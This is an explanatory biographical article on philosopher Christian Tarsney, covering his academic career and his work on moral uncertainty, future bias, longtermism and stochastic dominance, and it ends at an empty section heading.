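# Christian Tarsney: his career and his work on decision theory, longtermism and AI

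## Education and academic posts, from Maryland to Toronto

Christian Tarsney is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto. He works on ethics and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when you can't be sure what each option will lead to. Most of his papers are about choices with high moral stakes, such as how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, or what to do when unsure which moral theory is true. In the last few years he has also started writing about AI. In a 2025 interview for *Philosophy News*, published by the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy, Tarsney called his work "very theory-driven", though he also thinks the point of ethics is "to figure out what to do in important practical contexts".

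A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of 1,000, with nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, the same as a guaranteed 10. The textbook rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value. This seems sensible for everyday gambles, but it is much harder to accept when the rule favors a one-in-a-billion chance of something vast over a sure and substantial good. Tarsney has spent much of his career on cases like that.

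Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main consideration, or the main one, in important choices made today. The usual argument for it relies on expected value. If a trillion people might live in the future, then lowering the risk of losing that future by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. In an abstract in the Population Wellbeing Initiative's *New to PWI's Research?*, Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen, two philosophers who later worked at the same Texas research group as Tarsney, define longtermism as the view that what we do affects the expected value of the world mainly through the far future. They think the argument is straightforward for anyone who adds up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. It fails for people who hold that an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone in particular, although Gustafsson and Kosonen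 argue that even these people may be led to longtermism by a different argument.

### Minnesota, Maryland and high school debate

Tarsney received a BA from the University of Minnesota in May 2011 and a PhD from the University of Maryland in August 2017, according to his curriculum vitae (Tarsney 2025). Dan Moller supervised his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk: A Moderate Defense of Hedging*, which is about how to act when uncertain of basic moral principles. Tarsney told the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy that he started graduate school "fully intending to become a philosopher of time" but moved to ethics around his third year.

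His teaching shifted in the same way a little later. In 2014 he taught Maryland undergraduates the philosophy of time, the metaphysics of mind and a course called Time's Arrow. By the fall of 2015 he was teaching moral philosophy, and in the spring of 2016 he taught political philosophy. In 2016 the university gave him a teaching award that goes to about 2% of its graduate students. It then gave him a dissertation fellowship for his final year, one of ten among roughly 4,000 students. He spent the spring of 2017 as a visiting student at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

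By then he had been teaching philosophy for over a decade, mostly to teenagers. Tarsney coached Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format built around questions of value, from 2005 to 2017. He started six years before finishing his first degree and stopped only when he had his doctorate. He was head coach at two Minnesota high schools, St. Louis Park and Hopkins, and coached national champions at the high school and middle school levels. From 2011 to 2016 he also lectured in philosophy at the Victory Briefs Institute, which he describes as the largest summer institute for this kind of debate, and he directed its curriculum for the last two of those years. In January 2017 he gave a talk at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association on competitive debate as a way to teach philosophy.

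Tarsney's first post after his PhD was a one-year fellowship at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, from September 2017 to August 2018. Groningen's Centre for Philosophy, Politics and Economics was new, and he helped organize its first conference in his first month. In January 2018 he organized a winter school on uncertainty, disagreement and conflict. He was also becoming a regular speaker in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. In May 2018 he spoke to the movement's Groningen group about whether moral uncertainty is a reason to support several causes instead of one. His next employer also drew its questions largely from effective altruism.

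### Oxford and the Global Priorities Institute

Tarsney joined the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford as a research fellow in September 2018, the year it opened. GPI's *History of GPI* describes the institute's mission as tackling unresolved questions that are crucial for people who want to do the most good, counting everyone's good impartially. The staff also wanted other academics to take up these questions, because universities had mostly neglected them. Philosophers and economists, and later some psychologists, worked there on topics such as the ethics of the long-term future, the risk of human extinction, animal welfare, and how to give money away well.

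The philosopher Hilary Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute. The economist Eva Vivalt later took over, on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with building a community of researchers where none had existed. Vivalt planned to add more empirical economics, start work in psychology, and explore whether the institute could contribute anything useful on AI. Decision-making under uncertainty, Tarsney's subject, was already a core area, and Vivalt expected it to remain one.

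Part of the Global Priorities Institute's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. After Tarsney's time at the institute, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million) for operating costs, on top of support from February 2023. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. It announced the closure without giving a reason and said it hoped a wider community of researchers would carry on parts of the work.

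Tarsney also helped run the institute. He was acting assistant director for philosophy from January 2020 to December 2021, then acting director until April 2022, covering for a parental leave. He was assistant director for philosophy from May 2022 until he left that September. He was then a senior research affiliate until the institute closed.

Tarsney also set up a working group in 2018 on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinitely much value, and ran the institute's work-in-progress colloquium for three years. In 2021 he co-organized a group on social justice and longtermism. In 2019 he ran working and reading groups on the epistemology of long-term prediction, meaning what anyone can reasonably claim to know about the distant future, and in December he organized a workshop on "Predicting and Influencing the Far Future". Between October and December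 he gave two public lectures on the same problem, one at an effective altruism conference and one at the London School of Economics. The second was called "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", which is also the title of a paper he published in 2023. The paper seems to have grown out of these groups and talks, or at least alongside them.

Tarsney's teaching at Oxford was close to his research. In the summer term of 2019 he taught a graduate seminar, Topics in Global Priorities, with William MacAskill, the philosopher who later wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism. In the summer term of 2022 he taught a seminar on his own about small chances of enormous payoffs. Tarsney (2022) lists it as "Fanaticism", while the 2025 version of the same document lists it as "Pascalian Risks", after Pascal's wager. He also supervised student theses on related puzzles. One undergraduate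 wrote about cluelessness, the worry that we have no idea whether the long-run effects of our acts are good or bad. Another asked whether someone who believes that nothing matters is still rationally required to act as though something does.

Several of the people he met at Oxford became co-authors. He worked with Teruji Thomas on how to evaluate changes to a very large world, and they wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on moral decisions under uncertainty with MacAskill. Greaves and Tarsney wrote a chapter on the scope of longtermism. Tarsney also co-supervised Hayden Wilkinson's doctoral thesis on infinite ethics at the Australian National University from 2020 to 2021, and they later wrote a chapter on whether longtermism holds in an infinite universe.

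Tarsney has also continued to work on the philosophy of time, with a separate group of collaborators. He has worked with Kristie Miller, Andrew Latham, Hannah Tierney, James Norton and Preston Greene, in various combinations, on why people prefer their pleasures to be in the future and their pains in the past. The University of Sydney supported this research with a grant of A$5,000 in 2019.

### Texas and the Population Wellbeing Initiative

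In September 2022 Tarsney moved to the University of Texas at Austin as a research fellow at the Population Wellbeing Initiative. The university's Population Research Center describes the initiative as a network of researchers in economics, demography and "evaluation for long-term social welfare". They study fertility, parenting, the future of population growth and population ethics. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

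The director, Dean Spears, is an economist and demographer who has written a book with Michael Geruso about the prospect that the world's population will shrink, and what that would mean. The researchers listed on the Population Wellbeing Initiative's *People* page are mostly economists or demographers, with a sizeable minority of philosophers. Some had ties to Oxford. Kosonen came from a doctorate there on tiny probabilities of huge value, and Kevin Kuruc, the managing director, was an affiliate of GPI, as was Tarsney. The two groups had worked together before the move. In 2021 Tarsney, Spears, Kuruc, Greaves, MacAskill and many others co-wrote a statement on the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

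Bloomberg reported that the Musk Foundation gave the university $10 million for the initiative in 2021, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations. See Details* (2023). Elon Musk has warned for years about falling birth rates. The evidence linking the gift to the initiative is decent but indirect. The foundation's tax filings mention only a gift to "support research programs", according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility*. Bloomberg made the connection through interviews and academic documents, and the university declined to comment, citing donor privacy laws.

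Some of the research supports those concerns. Spears, Geruso, Kuruc and two colleagues calculated that a smaller population would do little for the climate, and that this benefit is small compared with the innovation the world would lose. Other work from the group gives less support to the case for more births. Kuruc has argued that faster population growth brings both people and ideas forward in time, which need not leave any individual better off. Nicholas Lawson and Spears built a model in which abortion bans can lower birth rates while harming women's welfare. Tarsney's own papers from the Texas years address more abstract questions about what makes one population or one gamble better than another, and it would take a lot more argument to draw a view about birth rates from them.

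He wrote several of those papers with people he worked with in Texas. In 2023 he, Geruso and Spears published a short reply to a proposal for ranking populations by adding up the average wellbeing of separate groups. With Spears and the philosopher Harvey Lederman he wrote about incomparability, the idea that sometimes neither of two outcomes is better, yet they aren't equally good. *Philosophical Review* has accepted one of the papers from that collaboration. In October 2022 Tarsney listed ethics and decision theory as his specialisms. He and Brad Knox later won a grant to lead an interdisciplinary project on how AI agents make decisions, and by August 2025 he had added the philosophy of AI to his specialisms.

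### Toronto

The Texas fellowship ended in July 2025, the same month that GPI closed. In August, Tarsney started at Toronto as an assistant professor, based at the university's Scarborough campus and also a member of the graduate department. This is his first tenure-stream job, meaning one that can become permanent, after eight years of research fellowships in three countries. He also returned to regular undergraduate teaching, which he had last done at Maryland. His courses for the first year were in political philosophy, bioethics and the ethics of AI. Julia Nefsky, who chairs the Scarborough department, said in the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy magazine that the appointment strengthened its political philosophy as well as its ethics. Tarsney's new colleagues include Andrew Sepielli, whom he credits with a huge part in getting philosophers to take moral uncertainty seriously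 in the early 2010s.

Tarsney was still an assistant professor at Toronto in 2026, according to his website in May and the Foresight Institute's profile *Christian Tarsney*, which was online in August. AI is now among his main research interests, according to the profile.

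## Doctoral work on moral uncertainty, and a second line on time

Moral uncertainty, the subject of Tarsney's dissertation, is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are true, rather than about the facts. Someone can know exactly how a pig lived and died and still be unsure whether eating it is wrong.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a moral theory on which eating meat is a small good, worth +1, and a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which it is a grave wrong, worth -100. Abstaining is worth 0 on both. If she follows the theory she finds more likely, she eats the meat. Moral hedging means weighing the reasons given by every moral theory one finds possible, by the theory's probability and by how much is at stake according to that theory. In its simplest form, she calculates the expected value of eating meat across the theories, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-100) = -9.1. This is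 less than 0, so she abstains.

However, the +1 and the -100 come from different theories, and it isn't obvious that they are on the same scale. If she divides every value in the second theory by 1,000, that theory still ranks all her options in the same order. But the grave wrong is now worth -0.1, so the sum is 0.9 - 0.01 = 0.89, and she eats the meat. Changing only the unit has reversed the answer, so anyone who defends hedging has to explain how to put the theories on a common scale.

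In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) defends hedging against two groups of critics. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think that what you ought to do doesn't depend on your moral beliefs. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman think you should act on your likeliest theory. Tarsney thinks this second view ignores the stakes. Suppose you are 80% sure that you have a weak duty to keep a promise by donating to a high school reunion fund, and 20% sure that you have a much stronger duty to give the money to very poor people instead. On a hedging view, the stronger duty can outweigh the weaker one even though it is less likely.

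He also thinks most people should be quite uncertain about ethics. Thoughtful people have disagreed about it for millennia, and philosophers still have no agreed method for settling it. Many past societies accepted slavery, and our descendants will probably find some of our views just as perverse. People are overconfident on factual questions, where psychologists can check their answers, so they may well be overconfident about morality too.

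### Why moral beliefs might matter

If a glass contains gasoline but you believe it contains gin, then in one sense you ought not to drink it, and in another sense drinking it is rational given what you believe. Tarsney's claims are only about what is rational. He isn't trying to show that moral beliefs change what is right or who deserves blame.

His main argument relies on the enkratic view of rationality, on which being rational means acting on your beliefs about what is valuable. The main rival is the Humean view, on which it means doing what you think will best satisfy your desires. Tarsney compares them using the example of Simon, who believes that fasting in the desert would be best, but that endless partying would better satisfy his desires. Tarsney thinks fasting is the more coherent choice, because Simon could justify it to himself. A committed Humean can deny this. But most people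 have some desire to do what they think is right, so even Humeans should usually accept that moral beliefs are relevant to what it is rational to do.

This only covers things a person believes, and someone with a credence of 0.1 that eating meat is wrong doesn't believe that it is. To show that small credences matter too, Tarsney compares moral uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about facts. In a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs. One is a complete cure and another is a deadly poison, but she can't tell which is which. The third is a reliable partial cure. Nearly everyone would prescribe the partial cure, although the doctor knows it isn't the best drug. Telling her to prescribe the best one wouldn't help, because she could only do so by luck.

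In Tarsney's moral version, a world dictator is evenly split between two theories, one on which only pleasure matters and one on which only human excellence matters. A Spartan society would score 100 for excellence and 0 for pleasure. A society of people in pleasure machines would score 0 for excellence and 100 for pleasure. A free society with a strong safety net would score 95 on both. Choosing the free society seems reasonable, even though it is certainly not the best on either theory. Tarsney concedes in a footnote that the example is weaker evidence because most people already prefer the free society, and he invites readers to discount it.

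A better argument, I'd say if this were a seminar, is the one about fish.

Whether fish feel pain is hard to class as either a factual or a moral question, because the answer may depend partly on what pain is, which dissection can't settle. Someone with a credence of 0.4 that fish feel pain would naturally give the possible suffering of fish 40% of its full weight. If that is reasonable, a rule that forbids hedging only when a question counts as "moral" looks arbitrary.

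### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson thinks the comparison with factual uncertainty fails. In a 2014 paper he argued that someone who avoids meat because it might be wrong has a bad motive, since they care about morality in the abstract, while good people care about animals, friends and promises. He calls caring about morality in this way moral fetishism, a term from the philosopher Michael Smith.

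Tarsney replies that people can act for a reason without constantly thinking about it. A pilot doing safety checks cares about the passengers without thinking of them at every step. Tarsney also borrows an idea from Jamie Dreier, that a good person wants to care about whatever matters. If she begins to suspect that animal suffering matters, she tries to care about it more, and then avoids meat for the animals' sake. This seems right for long-term habits, but it works less well for one-off choices, since she may have to order dinner before she has come to care about the animals.

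Weatherson also describes a man called Bob, who gives some credence to the view that appreciating beauty makes a life go better, even for people who don't enjoy art. Bob passes a gallery he would lose nothing by visiting, and doesn't go in. Weatherson sees nothing irrational in this, and thinks the same is true of someone who eats meat despite some moral doubt. Tarsney thinks the example is misleading because few people find Bob's theory of beauty plausible. He instead imagines someone who is fairly sure that wellbeing consists of moment-to-moment feelings, but gives some credence to the view that overall satisfaction with life matters too. It seems reasonable for her to give up a little pleasure now and then for something she will look back on with satisfaction.

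### Comparing value across theories

None of this provides an exchange rate. Ted Lockhart, whose 2000 book started the recent debate, proposed that in any choice we should treat the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. In the meat example this makes the stakes equal by definition, so the woman follows the theory she thinks more likely. Drawing on Andrew Sepielli, Tarsney points out in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that the exchange rate also changes from one choice to the next. Someone who follows Lockhart's rule can end up knowingly choosing a course of action that is worse than an alternative on every theory she considers possible.

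Tarsney's own proposal is content-based aggregation, which compares theories only where they share principles. His simplest case in the dissertation is Alice, who is certain that she should bring about the best consequences and that pleasure is valuable. She is unsure whether beauty is also valuable in itself. On one of her theories only pleasure counts. On the other, both count, and we can define a unit of beauty as the amount worth the same as one unit of pleasure. The theories agree completely about pleasure, including why it is valuable, so Alice can use it as a common measure. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, an option with h units of pleasure and b units of beauty has an expected value of:

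p × h + (1 - p) × (h + b) = h + (1 - p) × b

If p is 0.6, a party with 10 units of pleasure and no beauty is worth 10. A museum visit with 7 units of pleasure and 10 of beauty is worth 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 11, so Alice goes to the museum, even though the party is better according to the theory she thinks is more likely. She can't divide the values in one theory by 1,000, because then the two theories would no longer assign the same value to pleasure.

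The same method would work for eating meat if the two theories agreed about the value of the eater's pleasure and differed only on whether animal suffering counts. It is much harder to use if one theory is about consequences and the other is about absolute rights. Even two theories that both value pleasure may not value it equally. Tarsney gives the example of Alex, who thinks that if there are objective moral truths, only pleasure matters, and that if there aren't, morality is about whatever people happen to value. Alex has no obvious reason to think a unit of pleasure is worth the same in both cases.

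Shared principles don't always lead to expected values, either. David believes in absolute moral prohibitions, and he thinks a prohibition applies whenever he would probably be violating it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but Thomas may be an innocent threat, and David isn't sure whether killing innocent threats is forbidden. If he is 80% sure that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% sure that such killing is forbidden, the chance of a violation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This is just below his threshold of 0.5, so the prohibition doesn't apply.

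In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen denies that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories. As Tarsney presents the argument, a theory's values only represent how it ranks options, including gambles. Many sets of numbers represent the same ranking equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both rank days by temperature, so the ranking doesn't determine a unit for comparing one theory's values with another's.

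Tarsney replies that this gets many theories backwards. Classical utilitarians start from the claim that pleasure is valuable and work out from there which gambles to take. He adds that the same reasoning would rule out comparisons between people. We couldn't say, for example, that one person's agonizing death is worse for them than a mild itch is for someone else. The reply is convincing for theories like utilitarianism but helps less with a theory that consists only of a ranking, and Tarsney accepts that some theories may be incomparable.

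This is part of why he calls his defense "moderate". He argues that hedging is rational for many people in many circumstances, and that we shouldn't stop comparing theories just because we can't compare some of them. Investors still use expected returns even though some of their other choices involve values they can't compare.

### From the thesis to later papers

Tarsney included an early version of *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) as an appendix to the dissertation. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better outcomes. In one of his examples, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to argue that if the chance of breaking a promise is at least 0.5 and helping the friend is certainly permissible, then going to the game is irrational. Frank Jackson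 and Michael Smith had objected to thresholds like this because risks add up. Two acts that each carry an independent 40% risk of wrongdoing are both below the threshold, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. Tarsney answers that deontologists judge acts relative to the particular choice in which they arise.

Some theories only rank options as better or worse, while others also specify how much better one option is than another. In *Vive la Différence?* (2021), Tarsney considers three ways to combine the two kinds. One can add structure to the simpler theories, remove it from the richer ones, or combine similar theories first and then combine the results. He tentatively prefers the third, as the least bad option. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill discuss moral uncertainty alongside uncertainty about facts in their *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry.

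### The regress problem

People can also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. Suppose George must choose between a guaranteed 100 units of lifetime wellbeing and a gamble with a 10% chance of 2,500 and a 90% chance of nothing. He has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which risk doesn't matter and the gamble is worth its expected value of 250, and a credence of 0.7 in a cautious theory on which it is worth only 50. The safe option is worth 100 on both. If George takes the expected value across the theories, the gamble wins, with 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 50 = 110. If he instead uses the cautious theory's method and takes the square root of each value before weighting it by his credence, the safe option wins, with 10 against about 9.69. Choosing between these methods requires him to decide whether to be cautious, which is what he is unsure about.

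He could look for a higher rule to choose between these methods, but he might be unsure about that rule too. Tarsney returns to this problem, which he had covered in the last chapter of his dissertation, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024). He argues that if a rule binds you only to the extent that you believe it, then whenever you doubt a rule, you need a higher one to deal with the doubt. A rational person is never completely certain of any substantive rule, so she would have to consult infinitely many. Rationality can't require that, so he concludes that at least one rule must bind people whatever they believe. Philosophers call this view normative externalism.

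Sepielli had suggested one way around it: the number of remaining options might shrink as you consult higher rules, until the choice becomes easy. Tarsney sees no reason to expect this, since people could disagree at every level. Sepielli also suggested that you may act on a rule you have some doubts about, as long as you don't consciously feel lost. Tarsney thinks this is too lax, because you can feel sure of a rule without having an answer to the evidence against it.

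Weatherson accepts externalism and thinks the rules that bind everyone are the true moral principles, which would leave no room for hedging. Tarsney instead thinks the rule that binds everyone is the enkratic principle. Someone can reject utilitarianism without being irrational, even if utilitarianism is true. But Tarsney thinks being rational just means acting on your beliefs about value, so the principle applies even to people who doubt it. The regress then stops at the second level, and George doesn't need a third rule.

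George does need to know what the enkratic principle requires, though, and Tarsney leaves this open in the dissertation. If it requires maximizing expected value, George should take the gamble, but if it only forbids stochastically dominated options, he may choose either. Tarsney can say that the correct version binds George whether or not he knows which version is correct. But that puts George in a similar position to the doctor who has to prescribe the best drug without knowing which it is, a case Tarsney himself used to argue for hedging.

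People who can't do all these calculations face a more practical regress, because they have to rely on rules of thumb that they may also doubt. Tarsney's solution is based on the time and effort that thinking takes. In an ice cream shop, he might first favor mint chocolate chip, switch to chocolate raspberry after thirty seconds, and decide ten seconds later that more thought isn't worth the wait. In the same way, it is rational to stop thinking about a moral choice when the likely gain from further thought is too small to justify the time and effort.

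### Why people prefer their pains in the past

Tarsney's other early line of research is about future bias, the preference for pains to be past and pleasures to be still to come. In a well-known case from Derek Parfit, you wake up in a hospital and can't remember whether you had a long, painful operation yesterday or will have a much shorter one later today. Most people hope they had the long one, although that would mean more pain overall.

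One explanation for future bias is that we can't change the past, so caring less about it is a useful shortcut. Tarsney challenged this as a justification in *Thank Goodness That's Newcomb* (2017). In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has forecast your choice and already acted on the forecast, so your choice is evidence about what has already happened. Tarsney described a case in which someone must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser pain in the future. In such cases, future bias can affect what people do as well as how they feel, and he argued that it therefore can't be defended as a harmless shortcut.

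He then helped test the explanation on ordinary people. In *Future Bias in Action* (2021), Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller, James Norton and Tarsney gave people imaginary scenarios, including some in which they could affect their own past experiences. People showed significantly less future bias in those scenarios, which suggests that our inability to change the past is part of the cause. But much of the bias remained, so there are probably other causes too.

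Another possibility is that people are biased toward the future because they believe that time really passes, with events moving from the future into the past. Latham, Miller, Tarsney and Hannah Tierney tested this in a 2022 paper, and their results didn't support it. But people gave more future-biased answers when asked to imagine that time passes in this way, so how the passage of time feels may still play some role. Both studies relied on what people said about imaginary cases, and it is hard to know how well anyone can imagine being able to change their own past.

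## Small probabilities, the far future and population size

Longtermists give the far future great weight because so many people might live in it. Their number only matters for our choices if we can predict how those choices will affect them. Forecasters do worse the further ahead they look, and it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their own actions even a few centuries ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the far future is big enough to make up for how little we can foresee.

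Tarsney assumes that more wellbeing is always better, whoever has it and whenever they live, and that people should maximize expected value. Both assumptions favor longtermism. He then uses mostly pessimistic numbers to test whether the case for longtermism still holds.

### A model of fading influence

Tarsney compares two ways a donor could spend $1 million. He estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The donor could instead fund research on pandemics that might end civilization. Tarsney counts only the research's benefits more than 1,000 years from now, which understates its value, since preventing a pandemic would also help people alive today.

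Suppose the research works, and humanity survives a thousand years that it otherwise wouldn't have. A war could still destroy civilization a century later. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the donor's research worked. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and writes r for the expected number per year. If r is constant, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(-rt). The expected value of the research is then:

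p × ∫ (value on Earth + value in space at time t) × e^(-rt) dt

Here p is how much the donation raises the chance that humanity survives the first thousand years. The integral covers the time from then until the universe, or the solar system if we never leave it, can no longer support life.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so he estimates p at 2 × 10^-14. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher, because the first efforts on a neglected problem usually achieve the most.

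He considers two futures. In one, people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion years of healthy life each year for up to 500 million years. In the other, they also spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star. The settled region is a sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. The table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the public health program.

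| Nullifying events per year (r) | Earth only | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the research is better if r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. That threshold is very demanding partly because p is tiny. If p were 10^-10 and future people produced 100 times as much value on Earth as we do, r would only need to be below about 0.006.

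Nobody knows what r is, so Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to rely on a single guess. If we give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to r being one in a million or lower, the combined probability is at least one in a million. Multiplying one in a million by 47 million gives 47, so the research still has a much higher expected value even if we are nearly certain that the future is much less promising. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast numbers of minds simulated on computers around stars raises the figure to about 160 billion.

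The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people who think extinction is likely should expect less benefit from preventing it, because a civilization that survives one danger will probably die from another soon after. Many longtermists answer that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will later fall, but Thorstad doubts this. In Tarsney's model, this worry amounts to a high r. Tarsney doesn't assume that the risk will fall over the far future, and he can reply that a small chance of a low r is enough. This is a good answer to someone who is merely pessimistic about r. But a reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the more extravagant space scenarios might be as low as 10^-1000, and Tarsney could only say that this seemed overconfident.

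Another worry is that civilizations may drift between good and terrible conditions, which could make the expected value of keeping one alive close to zero. Tarsney thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the good and bad almost exactly canceled out, but he says the worry deserves more work.

Wilkinson raises a more basic problem in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. He argues that our evidence may support a probability distribution over the future's value that has no expected value, because the probabilities of extreme outcomes don't fall fast enough for the sum to converge. Expected value theory would then never rank one real-world option above another. Tarsney's model gives a finite answer for any fixed r above zero, because the chance that the donation still matters shrinks exponentially while settled space grows only with the cube of time. If r is zero, the answer is finite only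 because Tarsney stops counting when the universe can no longer support life, and he mentions physical theories on which that time never comes.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives the epistemic challenge if we are willing to maximize expected value whatever the probabilities. On some reasonable views about the future, though, its advantage might depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10^-18 or less. This concern is much weaker for someone who thinks space settlement and a stable civilization are both likely. He also suspects that we should be longtermists on the scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

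### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney had already been working on an alternative to expected value, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though it pays nothing on heads, because both give a 50% chance of at least $1 but only the second gives a chance of $2. Almost all decision theorists agree that choosing a dominated option is irrational.

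In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney proposed that this is the only rule we need, so any option that nothing dominates is permissible. He noticed that the rule becomes much stricter once you include background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from what your choice affects. Without that uncertainty, the rule seems far too permissive, since it doesn't even require you to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10.

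A gamble with a 50% chance of 3 and otherwise nothing has a higher expected value, at 1.5, than a sure gain of 1, but neither option dominates. Suppose both options also include the same independent background value, which follows a Laplace distribution centered on zero. This distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially on each side. A larger scale spreads the distribution out more.

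| Background | Target for total value | Chance with the sure gain | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 1 | 100% | 50% |
| None | At least 3 | 0% | 50% |
| Scale 1 | At least 0 | 81.6% | 73.8% |
| Scale 1 | At least 3 | 6.8% | 26.2% |
| Scale 10 | At least 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Scale 10 | At least 3 | 40.9% | 43.5% |

The gamble dominates at scale 10 but not at scale 1. At scale 10, it gives a better chance of reaching every possible target, including those not in the table.

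Someone who gambles is equally likely to end up 2 better off or 1 worse off than with the sure gain. For any target, gambling helps if the sure gain would have left them up to 2 short and they win. It hurts if the sure gain would have reached the target with less than 1 to spare and they lose. Gambling is therefore more likely to help than hurt if the background is more likely to fall in the first range, which is 2 wide, than in the second, which is 1 wide. If the background is spread out enough, this is true for every target. At scale 10, the wider range has at least 1.7 times the probability of the narrower one. At scale 1, the probability falls so steeply in the lower tail that the wider range has only half as much. The gamble starts to dominate at a scale of about 2.1.

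Tarsney proves more generally that an option with a higher expected value will dominate if the background distribution is spread out enough and its tails shrink no faster than exponentially. So people can have reason to follow expected value without accepting it as a basic rule.

However, for any given amount of background uncertainty, some long shots won't dominate. With the background again at scale 10, suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and a 4% chance of an enormous prize. The sure gain raises the chance of a total of at least 0.5 from 47.6% to 52.4%, which is nearly 5 percentage points. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target by more than 4 points, however big the prize is, so it can't dominate the sure gain, and turning it down is permissible.

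Tarsney also compares two gambles with doing nothing, using a background that he is 95% sure lies within 500 lives of zero. Each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death. If success would save two lives, the gamble has positive expected value when the chance of success is above 25%, and dominates doing nothing when it is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives, the first threshold is 0.025% and the second is about 0.3%, or 12 times higher. The rule is therefore nearly as strict as expected value for ordinary risks, but much looser for small chances of large benefits.

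Our actual background uncertainty is far greater. Astronomers think the observable universe contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, and the whole universe is larger, with no known upper limit. Nobody knows how many of those galaxies contain beings whose lives matter, or how well those lives go. Tarsney thinks a spread equivalent to a billion lives is a conservative estimate. With that spread, a chance of saving astronomically many lives would have to be about one in a billion before it could dominate saving one life for certain. A 10^-30 chance of saving 10^52 lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but saving the one life would still be rational.

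In a footnote to his 2023 paper, Tarsney says that our background uncertainty is probably great enough to require the donor to fund the research, if it has the higher expected value. But he calls the case borderline, since other reasonable estimates would make funding it optional.

Oddly, uncertainty about distant galaxies could affect whether you must take a gamble on Earth. The argument also depends on caring about the total value in the world, since someone who cares only about the difference they personally make can ignore the galaxies. If the universe is infinite, it isn't clear how to define the background, although Tarsney points out that infinite worlds are at least as much of a problem for expected value.

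Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, thinks it is absurd to replace expected value with dominance entirely, and would rather keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the theory, which permits some terrible choices when there isn't much background uncertainty. But you can accept the mathematics without accepting that version. Anyone who thinks dominated options are irrational has to take the gambles that dominate, whatever else they believe about risk. Tarsney lists the later version of the theory, suitably cautiously titled *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

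Tarsney is willing to overrule his intuition against a gamble that looks like a wild long shot. If the gamble turns out to dominate, he thinks we have discovered a good reason to take it. He discussed the theory in a 2021 podcast interview as a possible solution to fanaticism. He was less sure that an argument could change how he felt about death, though he found one reasonably compelling: since we don't mind not having existed before we were born, we shouldn't mind dying.

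### Between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism

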